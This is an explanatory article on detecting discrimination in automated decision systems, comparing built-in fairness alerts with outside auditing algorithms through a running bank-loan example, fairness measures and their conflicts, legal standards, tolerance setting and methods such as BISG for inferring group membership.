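# Detecting discriminatory automated decisions with built-in alerts and outside auditing algorithms

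## What alert functions and auditing algorithms are

Alert functions and auditing algorithms are two technical ways to find out whether an automated decision system discriminates. A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. It can be a hand-written scoring rule, a model trained on past records or a language model that sorts job applications. The company or public body that runs it is the operator. An alert function is a component built into or attached to the decision system that raises a warning when the system's decisions look discriminatory. An auditing algorithm is a procedure that a separate party, the auditor, runs to test the system for discrimination by examining its inputs and outputs.

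Suppose a bank's loan system approves or refuses applicants from two groups, A and B, that differ in ethnicity. Each is a protected group because the law forbids discrimination based on ethnicity. The system is given each applicant's income, job history, postcode and repayment record, but not their ethnicity. A refused applicant from B cannot tell how the bank treated a similar applicant from A. The bank's staff can look up every decision but may never have sorted the decisions by group, so discrimination can go on for a long time. According to *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), it has usually been found through analyses done years after a system went into use.

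### How a system discriminates without the protected characteristic

Deleting ethnicity from the loan system's inputs does little to prevent discrimination if postcode stays in. If most members of B live in a handful of districts, postcode carries much of the deleted information, and a model that gives those districts lower scores also gives most members of B lower scores. A permitted variable that carries such information is called a proxy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, expects proxies in any sufficiently rich dataset, so that merely banning the use of race or sex is easy to implement but prevents very little discrimination. Deleting the proxies as well is hard, because several variables that each reveal almost nothing about group membership can reveal a good deal in combination.

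Training records are another source of discrimination, because a model learns from past cases, including the decisions people made in them. The best-known example is Amazon's CV-screening tool, which Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023) describe from press reports in *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*. Amazon built the tool from CVs it had collected over the previous decade, most of them from men. The tool discriminated against women, and Amazon had to discard it.

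Sometimes the records are accurate but the model is designed to predict the wrong thing. Kim imagines a hiring model that measures good performance by physical strength in a job where manual dexterity matters more, or by the ratings of biased supervisors. A more difficult case arises when women really do produce less in some workplace because harassment or a lack of mentoring holds them back. Even with accurate data and code that works as its designers intended, the model then passes that disadvantage on to the next set of applicants.

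A system can also work less well for one group. If few members of B appear in the bank's training records, the model's predictions for B tend to be less accurate, and it may refuse more B applicants who would have repaid. This can happen even when the bank approves the same share of both groups. Bartoletti and Xenidis (2022) point out in *Preliminary draft Council of Europe study on the impact of artificial intelligence* that speech recognition programs may misidentify words spoken by Black people much more often than words spoken by white people. The fairness measure one adopts determines whether unequal errors or unequal approvals count as the problem.

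Withholding the characteristic can even make discrimination worse. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) give the example of a college that asks applicants for letters from their teachers. If teachers write weaker letters for pupils of one race, those pupils will later earn better grades than their letters suggest. Only an algorithm that uses race as an input can detect this discrepancy and correct for it. Withholding the characteristic also makes discrimination harder to detect, because nobody can compare how the bank treats groups A and B without some way of telling who belongs to which.

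### What the law counts as discrimination

In European law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as the loan system would if it deducted points for belonging to B. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without adequate justification. Lending by postcode could be an example.

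Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect matters to the operator, because the law accepts a much more open-ended range of justifications for indirect discrimination. Gerards and Xenidis (2021), in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a study for the European Commission, expect opaque systems to lead to more cases being classed as indirect. It is hard to show that such a system treated someone differently *because of* ethnicity, and easier to show that one group fared worse. They worry that this will give operators more room to justify themselves and leave everybody with less legal certainty.

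US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is roughly equivalent to direct discrimination, from disparate impact. Disparate impact arises when a practice that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group and the decision-maker cannot justify it, regardless of intent. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical approach that would flag hiring decisions that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if nobody considered group membership.

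The comparison has to be between similarly qualified applicants. A gap between the bank's approval rates for A and B does not establish discrimination, since the applicants may differ in ways that are legitimately relevant to repayment. An alert or a failed audit is therefore evidence of a gap, and a court or regulator still has to decide whether the operator can justify it. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) covers 15 civil enforcement actions in the United States and concludes that fairness research, though theoretically rigorous, often fails to address investigators' practical needs. One of the research gaps it identifies is how to find an algorithm that is equally accurate and less discriminatory.

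### The two mechanisms side by side

"Alert function" is a descriptive label for what computer scientists call a *runtime monitor*, a program that runs alongside another and checks its behaviour as it happens. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), which uses bank lending as one of its examples, describes monitors that take in a long sequence of events and update their estimate of the system's bias after each one. In the loan system, such a monitor would update its estimate of the gap between A and B after each approval or refusal. It would raise an alert once the gap exceeded a tolerance, the largest gap that the operator or regulator will accept.

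A monitor of this kind cannot stop all the harm, because it must observe a series of decisions about real applicants before there is enough statistical confidence to raise an alert. The experiments in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* showed that early alerts can still significantly reduce the number of decisions an unfair system makes.

The auditor of the loan system might be a regulator, a university group or a firm hired by the bank. It could run a paired test, submitting invented applications in pairs that are identical except for some signal of group membership and comparing the answers. This requires only black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model, the code or the training data. The auditor could also obtain a file of past decisions and look for patterns in it. British regulators use "audit" more broadly. *Algorithmic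 audit*, a paper from the DRCF, the forum in which four of them cooperate on digital matters, also covers checking an organisation's governance documents and inspecting an algorithm's inner workings.

| | Alert function | Auditing algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Usually the operator | A separate party |
| What it works from | Real applications and decisions as they come through | Invented test cases, or records of past decisions |
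| When it runs | Continuously, while the system is in use | At chosen times, before or after launch |
| What it judges | The pattern so far, or a single decision | Usually a pattern across many cases |

An alert function uses data from real applicants, but the operator controls it and can set a generous tolerance or ignore the warnings. An outside auditor has no stake in the result unless the operator is paying for the audit. However, the auditor usually has less information and examines the system at only one point in time, and the system may change soon afterwards.

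Built-in alerts and outside audits can overlap. Monitors need no knowledge of how a system was built, so *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) recommends them as trusted third-party watchdogs. The related *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) assumes that the monitor will often belong to a third party who can observe only some of each applicant's features. A regulator with a live feed of the bank's decisions would be monitoring and auditing at once. In such cases, asking who controls the tool and who receives its alerts is probably more useful than arguing over what to call it.

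### Where the ideas came from

Before paired tests were used on software, social scientists used them to find out whether employers or sellers discriminated. Ordinary statistics could not settle the question, because real applicants differ in many respects at once. In a correspondence study, the researcher sends out applications from fictitious people who are identical apart from the trait of interest, and counts the replies. In other versions, matched testers appear in person. Kim cites several of these field experiments as the model for auditing algorithms, including Ian Ayres's 1991 study of car negotiations, David Neumark and colleagues' 1996 study of restaurant hiring, and Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, which compared the prospects of job applicants called Emily and Greg with those of applicants called Lakisha and Jamal.

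Researchers later automated the sending and moved the method online. The automated versions date from the 2000s, according to lecture slides from Penn HCI, which also describe a 2017 experiment on Airbnb, the home-rental site. Hosts in that experiment were 16% less likely to accept a guest with a Black-sounding name than one with a white-sounding name. The experiment still tested human hosts, but the method can be applied to a decision system by changing only the recipient. Bartoletti and Xenidis have proposed that equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law, send test CVs and credit applications to companies that use algorithms to make decisions.

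Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, argued for auditing algorithms in 2017, despite much scepticism. Her essay responds to *Accountable Algorithms*, an article published the same year by Joshua Kroll and colleagues. Kroll's group thought it naive to demand disclosure of source code, since reading code may not reveal what a program does. They preferred to build systems from the start so that outsiders could verify certain properties. They thought auditing was a weak substitute because nobody can test every possible input, and comparing inputs with outputs reveals little about why a difference arose.

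Kim grants the point about causes but replies that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, where no design technique can reach them. One proposed technique was to hire a few candidates at random, including some the model rates poorly, and to update the model when they do better than predicted. This works if the model has simply misjudged them. But if the supervisors who assess the new recruits are biased, the extra data will confirm the error, so someone has to look at the actual outcomes.

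Kroll's group also raised a legal objection to auditing. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because virtually all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters. If that ruling stops employers from correcting a biased process after the fact, audits will find problems that employers cannot legally fix. Kim reads the case more narrowly, because New Haven took something away from identifiable people who had prepared for an announced exam, while an employer who changes a hiring algorithm for future applicants upsets no comparable expectation. Kim also cites a later appeals court decision that let Buffalo's police department replace an old promotion exam with a new one. Kim's reading seems right for future changes, but reversing decisions that people have already received would be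 much closer to what New Haven did.

Sendhil Mullainathan, who had helped run the CV experiment, made a more optimistic argument with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein. Their paper *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020) argues that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination but also make it easier to detect, because they must be specified more precisely than human decisions usually are. As their longer 2019 paper explains, a manager accused of discrimination may lie or may not know what drove the choice, but an investigator can change one feature of an application, run the algorithm again and see whether the answer changes.

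The investigator can also examine which outcome the developers chose for the system to predict, which inputs they allowed and which past cases they trained it on. For the loan system, this would help show whether a gap comes from a bad choice of outcome or reflects inequalities outside the bank.

Detecting discrimination this way depends on someone keeping the training data and the model and letting investigators use them. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that without rules requiring it, detection could become harder than it is now. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* accepts their main conclusion but adds that there had been no systematic analyses of how employment algorithms perform in practice, because the systems are proprietary. The argument is convincing about what an investigator with full access could learn, but an outside auditor with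 black-box access can do little more than run repeatable experiments.

Gerards and Xenidis brought these ideas into European policy. They describe research on "screening" or "auditing" algorithms that could detect discriminatory patterns in another system, and suggest using them to assess systems before those systems reach the market, much as regulators require tests of new drugs. The results could also help developers find the fault. Related tools were already being used to detect discrimination by people. In a Dutch pilot project, an algorithm trained on examples of age discrimination searched about 2 million job advertisements and found more than 40,000 passages that could qualify as discriminatory.

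They want more than careful design because some systems keep learning after approval. Real-life data almost unavoidably reflect discrimination, and a system that keeps adapting to such data can absorb the bias while in use. A bank might launch a loan system that treats A and B alike, retrain it every month on recent cases, and have a discriminatory system within the year. The drug-testing comparison fits this reason rather badly, since a test before launch cannot find bias that develops afterwards. But Gerards and Xenidis also call for continuous monitoring of algorithms and their output, and for records of how learning systems change over time, which do address the problem.

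Computer scientists came to continuous monitoring through runtime verification, a long-established way of checking programs as they run when proving them correct in advance is too hard. In the early 2020s, researchers began to apply it to fairness. Their reasons resemble the European lawyers': designers only partly understand the system and its surroundings, both of which change, and people behave unpredictably. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, found that existing monitoring tools, built for other purposes, had critical shortcomings when applied to decisions about credit, jobs or criminal justice. Their own tool lets the user write a fairness condition concisely and displays the monitor's intermediate values in real time, so that a person overseeing the system can follow how they change.

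## Choosing a measure of discrimination and a tolerance

An alert function or an auditing algorithm can only check decisions against a standard that somebody has already set. The standard consists of a measure, which is a formula for the difference between groups, and a tolerance, which is the largest difference allowed. The choice of measure matters because the same decisions can pass one measure perfectly and fail another badly.

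### One loan system, several measures

Suppose the bank's loan system has decided on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and suppose somebody knows which of them would repay. (A real bank learns this only about the people it approves.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| – of whom the system approves | 540 | 360 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 400 | 600 |
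| – of whom the system approves | 60 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 90% | 80% |

In the formulas below, D=1 means that the system approves the applicant, Y=1 means that the applicant would repay, G is the applicant's group and ε is the tolerance. P(D=1 | G=A) is the probability that the system approves an applicant from group A.

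Demographic parity requires the two selection rates to be close:

|P(D=1 | G=A) − P(D=1 | G=B)| ≤ ε

The gap is 15 percentage points, so the system fails under any smaller tolerance. Demographic parity is easy to monitor because the calculation needs no repayment data, but this also means it does not account for any difference between the groups in ability to repay.

The four-fifths ratio uses the same two rates but divides the lower by the higher:

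P(D=1 | G=B) / P(D=1 | G=A) ≥ 0.8

Here the ratio is 0.75, which is a warning sign. Ratios and differences can lead to different conclusions. Selection rates of 3% and 2% are only one percentage point apart but have a ratio of 0.67. A bank that approves 95% of applicants from A and 80% from B passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it refuses applicants from B four times as often.

Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates only among applicants who share some legitimate factor L, such as an income band:

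|P(D=1 | L=1, G=A) − P(D=1 | L=1, G=B)| ≤ ε

If B's applicants have lower incomes, the 15-point gap might shrink or disappear within each income band. The loan table has no income column, so it can't show whether this happens.

Equalized odds separates the applicants by what they would actually do:

|P(D=1 | Y=1, G=A) − P(D=1 | Y=1, G=B)| ≤ ε

|P(D=1 | Y=0, G=A) − P(D=1 | Y=0, G=B)| ≤ ε

The upper line compares true positive rates, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. The lower line compares false positive rates, the share of bad borrowers who get one. The loan system passes both with no gap.

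A lender may care more about what happens after approval, and require equal repayment rates among the people it approves:

|P(Y=1 | D=1, G=A) − P(Y=1 | D=1, G=B)| ≤ ε

This gap is 10 points in the opposite direction. Approved applicants from B default twice as often as those from A, so a lender who looked only at this figure might conclude that the system is too lenient towards B.

All of these measures describe groups. A counterfactual test concerns one person, and requires the same decision whichever group that person belongs to:

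D(x, A) = D(x, B)

Here x is everything else in the application. The loan system passes trivially because it never receives anyone's ethnicity. A stricter version, counterfactual fairness, also changes whatever would have been different if the person had belonged to the other group, possibly including the postcode. This requires a theory of what group membership causes, and reasonable people will disagree about whether, for example, income is one of those effects.

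### Why the measures conflict

With these applicants, no realistic system could satisfy every group measure at once. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who would repay: 60% for A and 40% for B. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the repayment rate among the approved. Out of N applicants, the system approves TPR × p × N who will repay and FPR × (1−p) × N who will not. The ratio of the two must equal PPV/(1−PPV), which gives

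FPR = TPR × p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.111 = 0.15 for group A and 0.9 × 0.667 × 0.25 = 0.15 for group B. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this relationship holds for any system that makes yes-or-no predictions, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses Bayes' rule to show that if two groups have the same error rates and the same positive predictive value, they must also have the same base rate.

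Suppose the bank raises B's repayment rate to 90% while still approving 360 good borrowers from B. It can then approve only 40 bad ones, so B's false positive rate drops to 6.7%. A bad borrower from A is then more than twice as likely to get a loan as a bad borrower from B. B's selection rate also falls to 40%, which widens the gap in approval rates to 20 percentage points.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection rates is

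(TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates) = 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15

The gap in approval rates between A and B disappears only if their base rates match or if the system approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make the system useless. Greater accuracy makes the gap larger. A perfect predictor would approve 60% of A and 40% of B.

Many systems produce a score before they produce a decision. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a parallel result for these systems. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the applicants who score 70% repay, whichever group they belong to. It is balanced if the average score of good borrowers is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of bad borrowers. A score can be both calibrated and balanced only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk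 Assessments* (2017) gives the same two exceptions for yes-or-no predictions.

Both exceptions are rare, but the theorems concern exact equality, so they don't rule out meeting all three measures within a tolerance. If B's base rate were 58% instead of 40%, with the same error rates, the repayment rate among approved applicants would be 90% for A and 89.2% for B, and selection rates would differ by 1.5 points. With a tolerance of two points, the system would pass all three measures. An operator should therefore check the base rates before assuming that it has to choose between the measures.

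The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that calibration was the right criterion and that the tool met it, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts. Both findings can be true when the two groups reoffend at different rates, so more data could not have settled the dispute.

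*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. This would help a bank whose staff read the scores as well as the decisions. It does not equalise repayment rates across groups of approved applicants, because Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions.

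The choice therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates where a test only triggers a second look. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, since each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. For a medical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it suggests calibration. In lending, the obvious victims are good borrowers whom the bank refuses, so I would start with true positive rates if the repayment records are trustworthy. Sometimes they are not. If B's past borrowers defaulted more because lenders charged them more, the "true outcome" already contains discrimination, and equalized odds does not correct for it. Demographic parity avoids that problem and also works where no true outcome exists, as with housing advertisements.

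### Gaps that appear or vanish when cases are split

Conditioning on a further variable can change the answer completely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| History | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Whole university | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

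The university as a whole admits men almost twice as often as women, yet each department treats men and women alike. The gap arises because most women applied to the department that rejects most applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Splitting the results by department can also expose a gap. Suppose engineering admits 40 of 80 women and 15 of 20 men, while history admits 5 of 20 women and 30 of 80 men. The university admits 45% of each sex, so an alert on the overall rates would not go off. But both departments admit women at a lower rate than men, 50% against 75% in engineering and 25% against 37.5% in history.

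Splitting by a variable is justified only if the variable is a legitimate reason for different treatment. Splitting by department is reasonable if applicants choose their department freely and each department has its own places to fill. But if the university steers women towards history, comparing applicants within each department would hide the steering. Similarly, a bank that compared A and B only within the same postcode would hide any discrimination that works through postcode. A conditioning variable should be demonstrably connected to the purpose of the decision and should not result from the discrimination under investigation.

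*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* adds that the person who specifies the measure has to choose these factors in advance, from background knowledge. Otherwise an operator could try one variable after another until the gap disappeared, and a hostile auditor could do the same until a gap appeared.

Even a well-chosen split can miss discrimination. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the selection rates. Ferrara proposes comparing how much each feature contributed to each decision, and training a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently.

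### From a statistical gap to unlawful discrimination

The law usually allows a disparity to be justified, but none of these formulas takes justifications into account. Under Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, a disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

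In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that the workers had to identify the particular practice responsible, and that these raw figures were not enough. An alert on a single decision system helps here because it measures one practice separately from the employer's other practices.

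Courts generally also want a disparity that is unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter in practice, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, the 2025 study of 15 US enforcement actions. In one of its cases, New York's financial regulator investigated Apple Card lending decisions after customers complained that the card discriminated against women. The bank could explain each complainant's result by factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments, and a regression analysis showed no disparate impact. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

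The plaintiffs who sued SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, objected in part to its use of credit scores. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have poorer credit histories for historical reasons, and that credit history is of little use in judging tenants whose housing vouchers guarantee the landlord's rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its algorithm. An auditor who compared only applicants with similar credit scores would have missed much of the disparity that the plaintiffs complained about.

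The study calls this *cascading* bias, where one system's skewed output becomes another's input, and lists it as one of five gaps between research and legal need. Investigators also lack good ways to measure disparate impact in complex systems, work with incomplete company records, work without data on group membership, and find less discriminatory algorithms. The 15 cases are not a representative sample, and several ended in settlements, so they are better evidence of what investigators struggle with than of what courts will accept.

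### Less discriminatory alternatives

It is reasonable to search for a less discriminatory algorithm because models with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in how they treat groups, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Homeowners suing State Farm over its claims-processing algorithms have asked whether there is an equally valid method with less impact on Black policyholders. Allstate agreed to a new pricing algorithm when it settled a discrimination case, though it denied the claims.

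*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes a less discriminatory alternative as one that the defendant could find without undue hardship and that serves the same goal with less disparate impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects.

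Whether a model counts as less discriminatory still depends on the measure. A second loan model might make the same decisions about A but approve 380 of B's good borrowers instead of 360, with no extra bad loans. It would be more accurate and would narrow A's advantage in selection rates from 15 points to 13, but it would also open a 5-point gap in true positive rates in B's favour. A lawyer who works with selection rates would call it less discriminatory, but an engineer who had adopted equalized odds might reject it.

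Firms object that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since one more attempt might always find a better one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a stopping rule. A firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparate impact is large enough to justify training another, and can then show that it has searched sufficiently. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives regulators a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that no less discriminatory alternative exists. With little data, such a test will often fail to reject that hypothesis, and an operator should not be able to present this as proof that its model is the best available.

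### The American retreat from disparate impact

US federal agencies have recently moved away from treating disparities as grounds for liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that Title VII covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion would presume that selection procedures are job-related and accept any rational business purpose as a defence. It argues mainly that liability for disparities pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases.

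The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then approved a rule rescinding its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported in December. The guidelines included the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC had described as only a rule of thumb. The same week, the EEOC stopped requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), those figures usually could not prove discrimination, but they were often among the first things investigators looked at.

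An American operator now faces less risk of federal action over a gap in selection rates, though private lawsuits remain possible. The formula for the four-fifths ratio has not changed, but an operator can no longer defend a tolerance of 0.8 by citing current EEOC guidelines.

### Setting the tolerance

A fixed threshold works very differently for small and large groups. If a system gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection and each group has 20 applicants, the four-fifths ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time by chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this will almost never happen. But a ratio of 0.85 among 100,000 applicants passes, even though chance could not plausibly explain the disparity.

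Ferrara therefore proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to group size, and reporting the smallest disparity the data could detect. In the loan system, with 1,000 applicants per group, the 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. If the bank had instead approved 12 of 20 applicants from A and 9 of 20 from B, the rates would still be 60% and 45%, but the margin would be about 31 points, so the data would be compatible with no gap.

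A test can show that a gap is real, but not how large a gap people should accept. That depends on the harm and on what is achievable. A wrongly refused loan or a night in jail justifies a tighter tolerance than a missed advertisement. If another model of equal accuracy would reduce the gap to 5 points, a tolerance of 15 points is hard to defend. But a very small tolerance will produce so many false alarms that staff stop reading them.

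The operator knows the system best but benefits from a generous tolerance, so it should not make the final decision. Leaving the choice to the engineers who build the monitor is worse, because they would be settling a legal and moral question as a configuration setting. It would be sensible for legislators or regulators to choose the measure for each kind of decision and set the largest gap allowed. The operator could then propose a stricter limit, with written reasons, before anyone sees the results. People from the affected groups should also have a say, because they are harmed by any discrimination the tolerance permits.

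The settlement in the US Justice Department's case against Meta over housing advertisements set the measure Meta had to use, which was the difference between the audience eligible to see an advertisement and the audience that saw it, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta then had to build a system to reduce that difference.

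## Obtaining data on group membership and true outcomes

The loan example has so far assumed that we know each applicant's ethnicity and whether they would repay, but a real bank often knows neither. Every group measure requires the applicant's group, and equalized odds also requires the true outcome, which here is whether the applicant would repay.

Alert functions need data on group membership to compare groups, but they can work without much of the other data about each person. In the bank example in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 4, but the monitor has access only to the applicant's group and the bank's decision. It can still estimate the gap in acceptance rates between groups if the bank's criteria stay the same and the system has run long enough to settle into a steady pattern.

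### Ways to learn who belongs to which group

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking applicants | Best for those who answer, but those who decline may differ | The operator holds a sensitive record on each person | Direct, though applicants may feel pressed to answer |
| Linking to official records | Good where a register exists and its categories fit | The statistics office can return totals only | Usually a statute takes its place |
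| Inferring from name and address | Often wrong about individuals | Creates a sensitive guess about everyone | None, and most people never find out |
| Third party or encrypted computation | No better than the labels that go in | The operator sees only totals | Depends on how someone collected the labels |

The obvious way to learn applicants' group membership is to ask them, but the law may forbid it. US lenders generally may not ask about ethnicity or sex on consumer loans, although mortgage lenders must record both. Where asking is legal, a bank might wait until after the decision, because applicants may fear that their answer will count against them. But refused applicants then have little reason to reply. Suppose everyone answers except half of group B's refused applicants. B's selection rate then appears to be 450 out of 725, or 62%, and the 15-point gap between groups A and B disappears.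 It's better to ask everyone when they apply and to store the answers where the loan system can't use them.

Official records avoid the problem of people not replying to surveys. In an audit of Dutch student grants, for example, the national statistics office supplied totals by migration background. But a register of birthplaces does not record ethnicity, and it usually does not show who the grandchildren of immigrants are. France's census does not collect data on ethnicity.

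### Inferring ethnicity from name and address

The best-known method of inference is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009. It combines two weak clues, a surname and an address, into a probability. For one loan applicant it works like this:

1. Look up the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes the ethnic make-up of the people who hold each common surname. Suppose 40% of the people with this applicant's surname belong to B and 60% to A.
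2. Look up the address. Suppose 3 in every 100,000 members of B live in the applicant's neighbourhood, but only 1 in every 100,000 members of A.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group. B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and A gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
4. Divide by the total. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is 1.2/1.8, or 67%.

As a formula, with s for the surname and z for the neighbourhood:

P(B | s, z) = P(B | s) × P(z | B) / [P(B | s) × P(z | B) + P(A | s) × P(z | A)]

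The multiplication is valid only if, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when, for example, recent immigrants with distinctive surnames cluster in a few districts. Taking a spouse's surname also causes errors. Many Black Americans share surnames with white Americans, so the result for them depends heavily on the address. The method can easily misclassify those who live in mixed neighbourhoods.

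The auditor then has to use these probabilities to compare the groups. One option is to set a threshold, such as labelling everyone with a probability above 80% as a member of B. The other is to count fractions of people, so that an applicant with a 67% probability of belonging to B adds 0.67 of a person to B and 0.33 to A.

In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used BISG in a case against Ally, a car-loan company, which agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers. Industry critics argued that the method exaggerated the racial disparity.

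### How wrong labels change the gap

Random errors in group labels make a gap look smaller. Suppose 20% of each group in the loan example has the wrong label. The people labelled A are 800 real members of A and 200 members of B, and their selection rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%. The rate for those labelled B is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%. The 15-point gap appears as 9 points, which falls within a 10-point tolerance.

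With groups of equal size and an error rate of e in both,

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

An auditor who knows the error rate e can recover the true gap of 15 points by dividing the observed gap by 1 − 2e, but this division also widens the margin of error from about 4 points to about 7. Errors shrink the observed gap more when one group is much smaller. If 1,800 applicants came from A and only 200 from B, then at the same 20% error rate the people labelled B would include 360 members of A and 160 members of B, and the observed gap would be about 4 points.

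Errors from names and addresses are not random, though. The members of B whom the method labels correctly tend to live among other members of B, and the bank may treat those districts differently. The figures below use the same overall selection rates but split the applicants by district.

| | Districts where most people belong to B | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 35 of 100 | 565 of 900 |
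| Approved from B | 210 of 600 | 240 of 400 |
| Approved in total | 245 of 700 (35%) | 805 of 1,300 (62%) |

An auditor who labelled everyone by district would report a gap of 27 points, nearly twice the real one. The 400 members of B who live elsewhere do much better than the rest of B, and the auditor would count them as A. If the auditor instead counted each person in the B districts as 86% B and each person elsewhere as 31% B, they would report a gap of about 13 points, slightly too small.

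*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in real mortgage applications, using location as the proxy for race. Threshold labels generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that varied strongly with the threshold, while fractional counting tended to understate it. The auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the decisions, as with conditioning variables.

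A study of US tax audits used the two opposite errors to put bounds on a racial disparity. The tax agency does not ask people for their race, so Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues (2023) inferred it from names and addresses. They calculated the disparity with one method that should understate it and another that should overstate it, and used records with self-reported race to check that the conditions for this held. They found that the agency was auditing Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity. In the district example, the equivalent range would be 13 to 49 points. That would be enough to raise an alert if the tolerance were 10 points, but if it were 20, the auditor would need better labels.

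### Keeping the labels away from the operator

Applicants might be more willing to state their ethnicity if the bank never saw the answer. A trusted third party, such as a charity or a statistics office, could hold their answers, receive the bank's decisions and report only each group's selection rate. This is cheap and easy to understand, but one organisation then holds a sensitive file that it could leak or be ordered by a court to hand over.

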